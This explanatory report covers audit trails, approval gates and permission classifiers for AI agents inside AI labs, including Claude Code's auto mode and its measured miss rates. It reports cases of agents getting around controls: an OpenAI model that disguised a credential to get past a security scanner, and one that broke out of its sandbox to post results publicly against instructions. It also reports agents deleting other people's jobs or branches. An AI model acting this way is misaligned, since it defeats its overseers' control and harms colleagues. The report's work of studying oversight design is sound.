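# Audit trails and logging for AI code and research work inside AI laboratories

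## What audit trails and accountability mean inside an AI laboratory

An audit trail is a set of records that a reviewer can later use to establish who did what, and with what authority. Businesses keep audit trails of payments, and hospitals keep records of who opened a patient's file. AI laboratories, the companies that develop large AI models, now need audit trails for the work of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software tools, often over many steps. Each command (editing a file, running a program, sending a web request) is a tool call. A session is the whole sequence of instructions, tool calls and results in one piece of work.

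Inside a laboratory, agents edit the code that trains the company's next models, start training jobs on computing clusters, run evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and read internal data. A changed line in a training script may alter the next model, and weeks may pass before anyone notices. No engineer can watch every step, so laboratories rely on records that people can review later, and check some actions beforehand.

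### How much work agents do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counted only lines in production that it could attribute to Claude. Its leaders had earlier put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. The newest figure, from an amended stock-market filing summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. "Contributions" may not mean the same as merged lines, so part of the rise could come from a change in what was measured.

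According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

All of these figures are self-reported by a company with a commercial interest in how capable Claude looks. An outside review was more restrained. METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded in November 2026 that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their use of models as research assistants, though it saw some signs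 that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The counts above therefore measure activity, not the number of independent AI researchers. That activity is still a problem for record-keeping, because even an engineer who directs an agent closely doesn't see most of the commands it issues.

In one incident that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it had isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

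Suppose that a month later one of those jobs is found to have produced a faulty model. Somebody will want to know which settings Claude changed on which jobs, and whether it changed them back. They may also ask whether the engineer had the authority to let an agent experiment on other people's running jobs. Good machine records might show what Claude changed, but establishing the engineer's authority depends on a record of a human decision, which won't be logged automatically unless someone arranges it.

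### Logs, audit trails and auditability

A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes as they happen. Most computing clusters produce many logs, mainly for debugging. An engineer investigating why a program failed needs the error messages and the recent state of the machine, and can discard both once the program works again.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical facts to decisions. A reviewer can detect later changes to a tamper-evident record, even if nothing prevented them. The technical facts include data versions, configurations and evaluation results. The decisions are approvals, waivers and limits on use, recorded with the names of the people who made them.

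Developers' experiment trackers store the settings, data and code version of each training run, which helps a colleague to repeat it, but they often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators have to piece together which model version was live and who approved its release from experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. The example can't show how often this happens, but the difficulty is a familiar one in large organisations.

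This conception of an audit trail follows a model from training to release and monitoring. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trail's event types include the start of a fine-tuning run and the completion of a deployment, but not the tool calls, retries and handoffs that make up an agent's session. A laboratory needs to record both, because it uses agents to make its models.

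Nian and colleagues separate three ideas that people often run together:

- Accountability is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy, and can assign responsibility where it did not.
- Auditability is a property of the system. It produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for accountability to be possible.
- Auditing is the activity of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

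The separation is useful in practice because a laboratory can hire excellent auditors who get no answer, since its systems never produced the evidence, or keep excellent evidence that nobody audits. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, from the recoverability of individual actions to the integrity of the evidence. The framework remains a proposal because their evidence comes from open-source projects and they have not yet taken a complete audit of a deployed system to a verdict.

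They also distinguish auditability from observability, which means being able to see how a running system behaves. A dashboard may show every prompt and tool name, yet lack approvals, the identity of whoever called each tool, or protection against later editing. An operator can use such a dashboard to monitor the system at the time, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute six months later.

A monitor is a program, usually an AI model, that reads sessions and flags suspicious ones. A live monitor runs alongside the agent to catch harm in time for someone to stop it. An audit trail may draw on the same data, but people use it afterwards to establish what happened.

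### What accountability adds

*Auditable Agents* defines accountability rather narrowly, requiring that an auditor be able to reach a verdict but not that anybody act on it.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a fuller account in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), which defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Ojewale and colleagues similarly require identifiable actors, a mechanism for questioning them and the possibility of consequences, supported by records. If a laboratory is free to ignore an auditor's accurate report on its agents, the arrangement can meet the thinner definition but not Bovens's.

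When an agent did the work, the plausible actors to hold accountable are the engineer who started the session, the team that granted the access, and the company itself. The agent is a poor candidate. A company can retrain a model or switch it off, but it is hard to see how either makes the model answerable. A reviewer can ask the model why it changed a setting, but must check the reply against the record, as with any other output.

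The forum may be a manager, a security team, a safety committee or a body outside the company. Outside bodies differ considerably in their legal power to demand records. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees. That would create a forum able to ask informed questions, though it might not be able to impose consequences.

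*Auditable Agents* claims that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Bovens's distinction between explanation, judgment and consequences helps show where this claim holds. Explanation and judgment need records, because an engineer who cannot find out what an agent did has nothing to explain, and the forum can judge only the outcome. Consequences don't, because a laboratory could rule that every engineer answers for whatever their agents do, and enforce that rule without logs. The possibility of being punished without evidence is one reason for engineers to want good records too.

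### Preventive and detective controls

Accountants distinguish preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards.

Suppose a small firm pays its suppliers by cheque and requires a second signature on any cheque above £5,000. The second signature is a preventive control. At the end of each month, a bookkeeper who cannot sign cheques compares the bank statement with the firm's ledger. This is a detective control, which finds a false payment only after the money has gone. But it takes one afternoon and covers every cheque, including £40 ones that nobody would have countersigned. It may also deter staff who know it is coming. How much it protects the firm depends on how soon the bookkeeper looks and whether the firm can get the money back.

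In a laboratory, an approval gate serves as the second signature. It is a check by a person or program that an action must pass before it runs. Record-only actions run without prior approval and leave a log entry, and reviewing them later is the equivalent of the monthly comparison.

Real arrangements mix the two. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every agent action on its main internal platform before it runs, usually within seconds, and that a separate system analyses activity afterwards. Nothing on that platform is therefore strictly record-only. According to company figures reported by Mint, the monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That rate might be right, since most agent work is harmless, but any harmful action the monitor missed went ahead, and finding it is left to the later review.

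This is why a laboratory still needs records when it has preventive controls. Nian and colleagues add that even a blocked action needs an explanation, and that it should be possible to find out who overrode a block.

### From ledgers to computer security

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for hearing, because stewards once read their accounts aloud to the people who checked them. Written bookkeeping let people check a sum without the steward present. In 1494 Luca Pacioli, an Italian friar and mathematician, published a description of the Venetian method, in which a merchant noted each transaction in a rough daybook, then copied it into a journal and from there into a ledger, with cross-references between the books. A sceptical partner could trace a figure in the ledger back to the original transaction, and that path is the "trail" in "audit trail".

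In 1980 the security consultant James P. Anderson wrote a report for the US Air Force, "Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance", about the audit records that large computers already produced. Security officers had far more of these records than they could read. Anderson proposed that programs condense the records and report departures from a user's normal pattern, such as work at odd hours or unusually heavy reading of files. Later intrusion detection systems grew out of this proposal.

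Anderson also noted that such records would miss a user with enough control over the machine to work below the level at which it writes them, or to turn the recording off. An agent is in a similar position if it has administrator rights on the cluster that stores its logs.

The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the "Orange Book", made audit records a formal requirement. It graded computer systems by how far the department could trust them with sensitive information. From class C2 upwards, a system had to tie actions to individual users and record the time, user and type of each security-relevant event, and whether it succeeded. In the higher class B3, the system also had to alert an administrator when events pointed to an imminent breach.

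These rules assumed that each user name identified one person. This was never quite true, because people share passwords. It is much less true in a laboratory where one engineer can start many agents and where, as Anthropic notes, agents now delegate hours of work to other agents.

### When a log produces accountability

A log leads to accountability only if the software captured the event, a reviewer can tell who or what caused it, someone reads the record, and someone must answer for what happened.

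Capture comes first because a reviewer can combine records from several systems later but can't recover a field that none of them stored. In the case of the crashing training jobs, the log might record that Claude changed a setting but not what the old value was. The reviewer would then know about the change but couldn't tell whether Claude undid it.

Anthropic calls its 80% figure for code conservative partly because its attribution pipeline has gaps, so even its own data don't fully distinguish human from machine authorship. Accountability also requires tracing an agent's actions to a person. If one agent hands a task to another and the log records only the second agent's tool call, a reviewer can identify the second agent but not the engineer who made the original request.

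The volume of logs limits how much people can read. Anthropic's after-the-fact system flags roughly 100,000 sessions a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a human reviewer. Condensing records by machine was Anderson's idea, but it makes the reviewer dependent on the programs that choose the 50, so a log entry those programs pass over is of no use to the reviewer.

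The last condition, that someone must answer, is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a lab can write one engineer's name beside hundreds of changes. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a human four years. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If one of those fixes turns out to have broken something, Bovens's test requires that the engineer, or whoever else owns the code, have to explain why it was shipped to someone who has the power to act on the answer.

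## Why some actions need approval and others only a record

The case for letting an action run with only a record is older than AI agents. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, imagined someone with a deadline who arrives early at work and finds that a changed setting has stopped the office printer. Only the system administrator may edit the printer's configuration file, and the administrator isn't there. Ordinary users normally shouldn't edit that file, but here refusing access does more damage than allowing it.

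### Optimistic access control and breaking the glass

Povey, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, divided user actions into three kinds. The system permits legitimate actions and forbids dangerous ones. Questionable actions may be reasonable but need more privileges than the user normally has. Conventional access control is pessimistic, meaning that it blocks anything an administrator hasn't authorised in advance. Under optimistic access control, the system automatically allows questionable actions and records them. An administrator reads the record later and, if the action was unreasonable, can repair the damage, warn or punish the user, or withdraw the privilege.

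This requires more than keeping a log. Povey required every questionable action to have a compensating transaction, a second operation that returns the data to a valid state. The system also had to keep an append-only log containing everything an administrator would need to reconstruct the action and reverse it. His prototype, a program called tudo, copied a file before a user modified it. By this standard, a log that omits a setting's old value doesn't justify allowing the change.

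According to Zurko, in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, Povey opened a 1999 talk with the example of a hospital cut off on a stormy night. The night staff need information they aren't authorised to open, the system denies them access, and the patient dies. "Break-glass" access, named after the fire alarm, lets staff override the denial in an emergency and records the override for later review. Brucker and Petritsch, in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, point out that organisations usually add it to their existing controls ad hoc, without integrating it into the mechanism that enforces access.

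A doctor who uses a break-glass override has judged that the emergency is real and expects to defend that judgement. An agent with the same override might use it whenever a refusal kept it from finishing its task. Zurko reports that Povey's method assumes a large population of benign, cooperating users, and that people at the talk argued at length over whether it could apply to a hostile automaton. For agents, it seems safer to have a person decide when to use the override.

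### The argument and its premises

Applied to AI agents, the argument for record-only actions runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of what agents do is harmless.
2. People can undo most of the harm that agents do cause.
3. The record will reveal the harm while there is still time to undo it.
4. Someone will answer for it.

If all this is true, requiring approval for every action wastes a lot of time and adds little protection, so a laboratory should let most actions run and review the record afterward.

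Reasonable evidence suggests that most agent actions are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude did the classifying, and privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude also judged each call on its own, so it could have missed harms that build up over many steps. The results may not apply to agents inside a laboratory, because an agent with access to a training cluster probably has more ways to do expensive damage than many customers' agents do.

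Even a low rate of irreversible actions can produce a large number of them. Anthropic's internal monitor checked roughly a billion decisions in August. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, that would be about eight million in a month, though the real internal figure could be well above or below this. Knowing that most actions are harmless doesn't help a laboratory identify the ones to stop.

The premise that people can undo the harm holds best for code. Version control software such as Git keeps earlier versions of each file, so an engineer can reverse a bad edit in seconds. But restoring the file doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime. Povey saw this problem in his own system. If a user loosens the permissions on a password file for a few minutes, the administrator can tighten them again but can't be sure what the user did while the file was open, and the user can always call it an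 accident. Similarly, if a laboratory runs a training script for three weeks before anyone notices a faulty line, an engineer can easily fix the line but can't recover the computing time. Povey also had no clear account of how to reverse messages sent over a network.

Reviewing an action afterwards can also be too late to prevent harm. In Digital Health's *After the security storm*, Dr Thornton, a critic of a health database, objected that its protections against misuse relied heavily on retrospective audit, which he called "closing the door after the horse has bolted." He is surely right about the disclosure of a patient's record, since no later review makes the information private again. But if a corrupted dataset sits unused for a month, a reviewer who finds it in the second week can still prevent any damage. So a laboratory needs to compare how long a review takes with how long the harm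 takes to become permanent.

The last premise in Povey's scheme is that someone will answer for the harm. This settles who is to blame and also deters users, who know that an administrator may read the log and discipline them. Povey assumed this deterrent effect without measuring it, but the assumption is fair for employees who want to keep their jobs.

The assumption that being recorded deters misconduct is much less safe for agents than for people. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and a reprimand in one session may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company was testing internally. When a security scanner blocked the model, it found a way around the block and openly told the user so in its comments. An employee afraid of the reviewer would be unlikely to write that down. The visible record didn't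 deter the model in this case, though one case can't show that agents never respond to being watched.

With agents, then, laboratories have to rely on correction rather than the fear of consequences that deters employees. Engineers can repair the damage, narrow the agent's permissions and retrain the model. OpenAI paused access to its model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. These steps may make a repeat less likely.

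The people who answer for an agent can still be deterred. An engineer who expects to explain an agent's mistakes has a reason to think before letting it delete things. But this deterrent mainly influences which tasks and permissions she gives the agent, and hardly affects the thousands of commands it then runs.

### When asking is worth its cost

These premises hold for some actions and fail for others, so a laboratory needs a way to decide case by case. A simple expected-cost rule is that approval pays when

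q × p × (1 − r) × H > c

where

- p is the chance that the action is harmful,
- H is the harm it would do, in dollars,
- r is the share of that harm that people can undo after review,
- q is the chance that the approver catches a harmful action, and
- c is the cost of asking.

The left side is the loss that approval prevents on average. Reversible harm that nobody discovers in time counts as not undone, so r depends on the quality of the review as well as on the action. Deterrence lowers p where it works.

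The next two cases use invented but plausible numbers. In both, asking for approval costs $0.50, mostly in someone's time, and the approver catches half of all harmful actions.

Suppose an agent edits a file under version control. One in a thousand such edits is harmful, a harmful edit does $500 of damage, and review lets engineers undo 99% of that damage. Approval is then worth 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $500, or $0.0025 per edit. Since approval costs $0.50, the laboratory should record the edit without requiring approval.

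Now suppose the agent is about to delete running training jobs. One such deletion in a hundred is a mistake, and a mistake destroys $200,000 of work, none of which can be recovered. Approval is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 × $200,000, or $1,000, per deletion, so the agent should ask first.

Deletions should need approval even if mistakes are very rare, because asking breaks even at one mistaken deletion in 200,000. The answer for edits depends more on the assumptions. If reviewers find only about half of the harmful edits in time, r falls to roughly 0.5 and approval becomes fifty times as valuable, at 12.5 cents, which is still too little to justify asking. But if the file is a training script and a bad edit could waste $50,000 of computing, approval is worth $12.50. A laboratory therefore should not treat all edits under version control alike.

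The cost of asking for approval matters just as much. A program can check an action far more cheaply than a person can. If an automated check cost a tenth of a cent and caught as many harmful actions as a person would, it would be worth running even on the $500 edit. The low cost of automated checks helps explain how Anthropic can afford to check every agent action on its main internal platform.

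Human attention is scarcer, and each request uses some of it up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, and that over time many stop reading them closely. An unnecessary request therefore lowers q for the necessary ones, and c should include that loss.

The rule is also limited, whatever numbers are used, because it works with averages and nobody has a good estimate of p for an event that has never happened. If an action could cause harm that the company could never repair, banning it outright is easier to defend than relying on a calculation.

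### Claude Code's three tiers

Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a program takes over most of the approving from the user, is a working version of such a rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it has become the standard setting on several of the company's plans. The system sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, run without a check. So do commands that the user has approved in advance, although Claude Code suspends any advance approval broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs.
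- Edits to files inside the project's own folder also run without a check, because people can review them through version control.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action before it runs. This covers web requests, changes to files elsewhere, the starting of further agents, and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

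Reading a file does almost no direct harm (H is small in the rule), and people can reverse an edit (r is high). The classifier handles actions that are neither reliably low in direct harm nor reliably reversible.

Sorting actions by type of tool is quick but rough. An agent that reads a confidential file changes nothing, but it could then send the contents elsewhere, and the check comes only when it tries to. The expensive edit to a training script would also pass unchecked. The classifier can catch this edit when the agent launches the job, because it is supposed to judge what a script will do, not just the command that starts it. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that even a narrow advance approval can let a destructive variant of the command through. Users can send every shell command to the classifier instead, though this adds some delay.

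The classifier works from more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic puts into four groups:

- Destroying or exfiltrating data, for example by overwriting a project's history, mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data outside.
- Weakening security, by disabling logging, installing a lasting means of access or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing trust boundaries, as when an agent runs code from an outside source or searches stores of credentials for one that works.
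- Bypassing review or affecting other people, which includes releasing software to customers and modifying jobs that the agent didn't create.

The training-job example belongs under the last heading, and something similar has happened. An Anthropic user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might well have belonged to someone else.

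When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code brings in a person only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the classifier, not a person, makes most approval decisions. In Anthropic's small test of real cases, it missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked.

Under the current documentation, a user can lift a "soft" block by describing the exact action they want, but nothing the user says lifts a "hard" block. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) proposes a similar division between core prohibitions, which prevent disaster and always apply, and ancillary prohibitions, which only make disaster harder for an attacker to reach. The system enforces the ancillary prohibitions once a threshold, based partly on history and trust, has been crossed.

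Anthropic has also changed which actions it blocks. Its engineering post lists pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version of the code, among the blocked actions. The current documentation allows an ordinary push to that branch but still blocks a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The rule would support this change because engineers can reverse an ordinary push. If a laboratory's training jobs pick up the main branch automatically, engineers have less time to reverse a push, and the laboratory might reasonably restore the block.

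### Why disabling a log needs approval

Turning off a log does no direct damage, because every file and job stays as it was. If H includes only direct damage, approval has no value and the agent may turn the log off without it.

This reasoning is wrong because r, for every later action, depends on the log. Suppose agents go on to make 10,000 of the $500 edits described above. About ten will be harmful, causing $5,000 in damage. With the log, engineers undo 99% of that and the laboratory loses $50. Without it, they can still restore old versions but must find the bad edits unaided. If r falls to 0.5, the laboratory loses $2,500. Disabling the log has then cost $2,450, and asking first is worth 50 cents if more than one request in 2,450 is unjustified. The share is probably much higher, because agents rarely have a good reason to turn off logging. An agent that has just turned it off is also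 more likely than usual to be doing something a reviewer would object to.

Povey came to a similar conclusion from the structure of his system. The older model he adapted applies the same rules to the log as to other data. Povey couldn't do this, because an optimistic system relies on the log to recover everything else. He therefore had tudo keep the log in a separate area that only specifically authorised administrators could access. He also noticed that a user could stop the logging without touching the log, by filling up the disk. When space ran low, tudo aborted the session and reversed what the session had done. A laboratory that followed this example would halt an agent whenever its log stopped recording.

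If a laboratory lets most actions through because it records them, it should treat a ban on disabling logs as a core rule, even though the ban seems ancillary on Peisert and Bishop's division because a missing log is no disaster in itself. Claude Code's only built-in hard block covers data exfiltration, so a user who specifically asked for logging to be turned off could presumably have it done. A laboratory can add its own stricter rule. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, "deny" rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Anthropic also notes that the software enforces permission rules, so they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

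### Three hard cases

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's own machine and some on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected a group by pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

Suppose one in five such deletions removes more than the user wanted, the lost work is worth $2,000, and colleagues can restore 80% of it from their own copies. Approval is then worth $40, even though most of the harm is reversible. p is so high because the request is vague. If the user had named the branches, they would in effect have already approved the deletion. Anthropic makes much the same distinction. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch"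 does. In the second case, the user's request is the approval, so a record of only the command would omit it.

In another case from the log, an agent prepared to post a script on Gist, GitHub's service for publishing snippets of code, to share it for debugging. Claude Code blocks this, and by default it treats all such public sites as outside the user's trusted environment. The script may well contain nothing confidential, but if it contains confidential material, r is close to zero, because anyone may copy it before the owner takes it down.

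This happened quickly with OpenAI's long-running model. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The harm was probably slight, since the model had given away a training technique and no customer data, but closing the submission could not retract what it had revealed. The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on gates, since the model got through the one OpenAI had.

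The hardest case is a series of small steps that add up to a large one. The model that got past the security scanner was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. The scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI comments that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

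The decision rule still works when many small risks add up, because the burden of asking adds up too. If an agent makes a hundred unrelated edits, both sides of the inequality grow a hundredfold, so the result is the same. The result changes only when the steps together do harm that none of them would do alone. The rule then applies to the whole sequence, for which H may be large, and a single well-timed request for approval may be enough.

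OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Claude Code goes less far in this direction, with a classifier that treats chained commands as one action and receives the agent's earlier commands as well as the latest. Neither company has solved the underlying problem of recognising the sequence before its last step.

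### Separation of duties

This leaves open who should approve an action. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson published the model of commercial security that Povey later adapted. One of its basic protections against fraud and error is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person controls all of it. For example, an employee who can order goods, confirm their delivery and pay the supplier can steal from the company alone, but would need accomplices if those powers were split among three people.

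An agent shouldn't approve its own actions, widen its own permissions or control the record of what it did. Claude Code follows this principle in several places. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Claude Code also ignores classifier settings stored in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions. When one agent hands work to another, the classifier checks the handoff, because the first agent's instructions look to the second as if they came from the user, and every task would otherwise seem fully authorised.

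The agent and its approver are less separate than two employees would be. Anthropic runs the approving classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots. A human approver isn't necessarily independent either, because the engineer who started the session usually wants it finished and has much the same reason as the agent to see an obstacle as a nuisance. Povey suggested, as a topic for later work, that a system might require several people to request a questionable action before allowing it. That would be excessive for a file edit, and asking the owner would be enough before deleting running jobs.

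## How well human and automated approval work

How well an approval gate protects a laboratory depends on how often the approver stops harmful actions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of how people and Claude Code's classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered an agent's permission prompts in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

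Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

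| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5% (right-hand column). They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Adding routine human approval after the classifier would have raised the overall share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

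The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it chose what counted as clearly dangerous. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so 13.6% probably understates how well developers protect projects they care about, although testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The decline over a session is hard to interpret unless Anthropic timed the swap at random, because testers who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. The catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a program that refused everything would have scored 100%.

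Still, developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as these testers to match the classifier, so it seems safe to conclude that the classifier beats approving out of habit. The experiment doesn't show that it beats an engineer who stops work to study one risky change, because none of the testers was in that position.

### Why people approve without reading

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which shows that people do push back when they can understand a proposal and it is still easy to change. But many of those rejections are presumably disagreements about how to build something, so the 39% doesn't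 measure how well people spot danger.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If the prompts irritate a laboratory's staff enough, they may therefore bypass approval entirely.

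Human approval fails partly because of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that the user's own review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear, and reading such a prompt carefully doesn't help much. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

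Developers' own accounts of how they approve requests are more favorable than the experiment's results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

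Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who weren't (70% against 43%). The survey can't show why, but a laboratory may find that another security briefing doesn't reduce approval fatigue.

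Psychologists call this loss of response to a repeated stimulus "habituation", and researchers studied it in security warnings well before coding agents existed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain imaging and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported a field experiment in which users' adherence to permission warnings fell substantially over three weeks, but much more slowly when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

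These results make Anthropic's finding of a decline more believable, but not every study agrees. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication by Busse and colleagues that added a monetary incentive and did not reproduce the original habituation data. The replication also changed other details, so the incentive may not be the reason. If the incentive is the reason, people with something to lose may tire more slowly than paid testers.

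### How the classifier decides, and what it misses

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs and a few special configurations still started in manual mode. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" there works in auto mode.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without written reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it passes an action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material, reasons through it step by step, and either confirms or lifts the block. Most actions pass the first stage, which limits the company's spending on the slower second stage.

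Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 actions. But it also reverses some correct blocks, and the miss rate on real overreaching actions more than doubles. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because a tool that wrongly interrupts one action in twelve would soon lead people to skip the checks again.

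The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which the classifier missed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample is large enough to show that the classifier misses a meaningful share of overreaching actions, but too small to show whether it misses one in ten or one in four. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 cases, where chance alone would move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

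The 52 cases are a small sample, and how Anthropic chose them matters just as much. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed overreach is also harder for a program to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and decide what the classifier should read, and a system usually scores better on cases used to develop it.

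In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

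This suggests that classifiers should screen commands and people should answer questions about what they intended. People are poor at spotting one dangerous command among fifty routine ones, but the person who gave an instruction knows better than any classifier what she meant by it. Asking her whether she wants the branch's history overwritten is usually a better use of her attention than asking her to approve a line of shell code.

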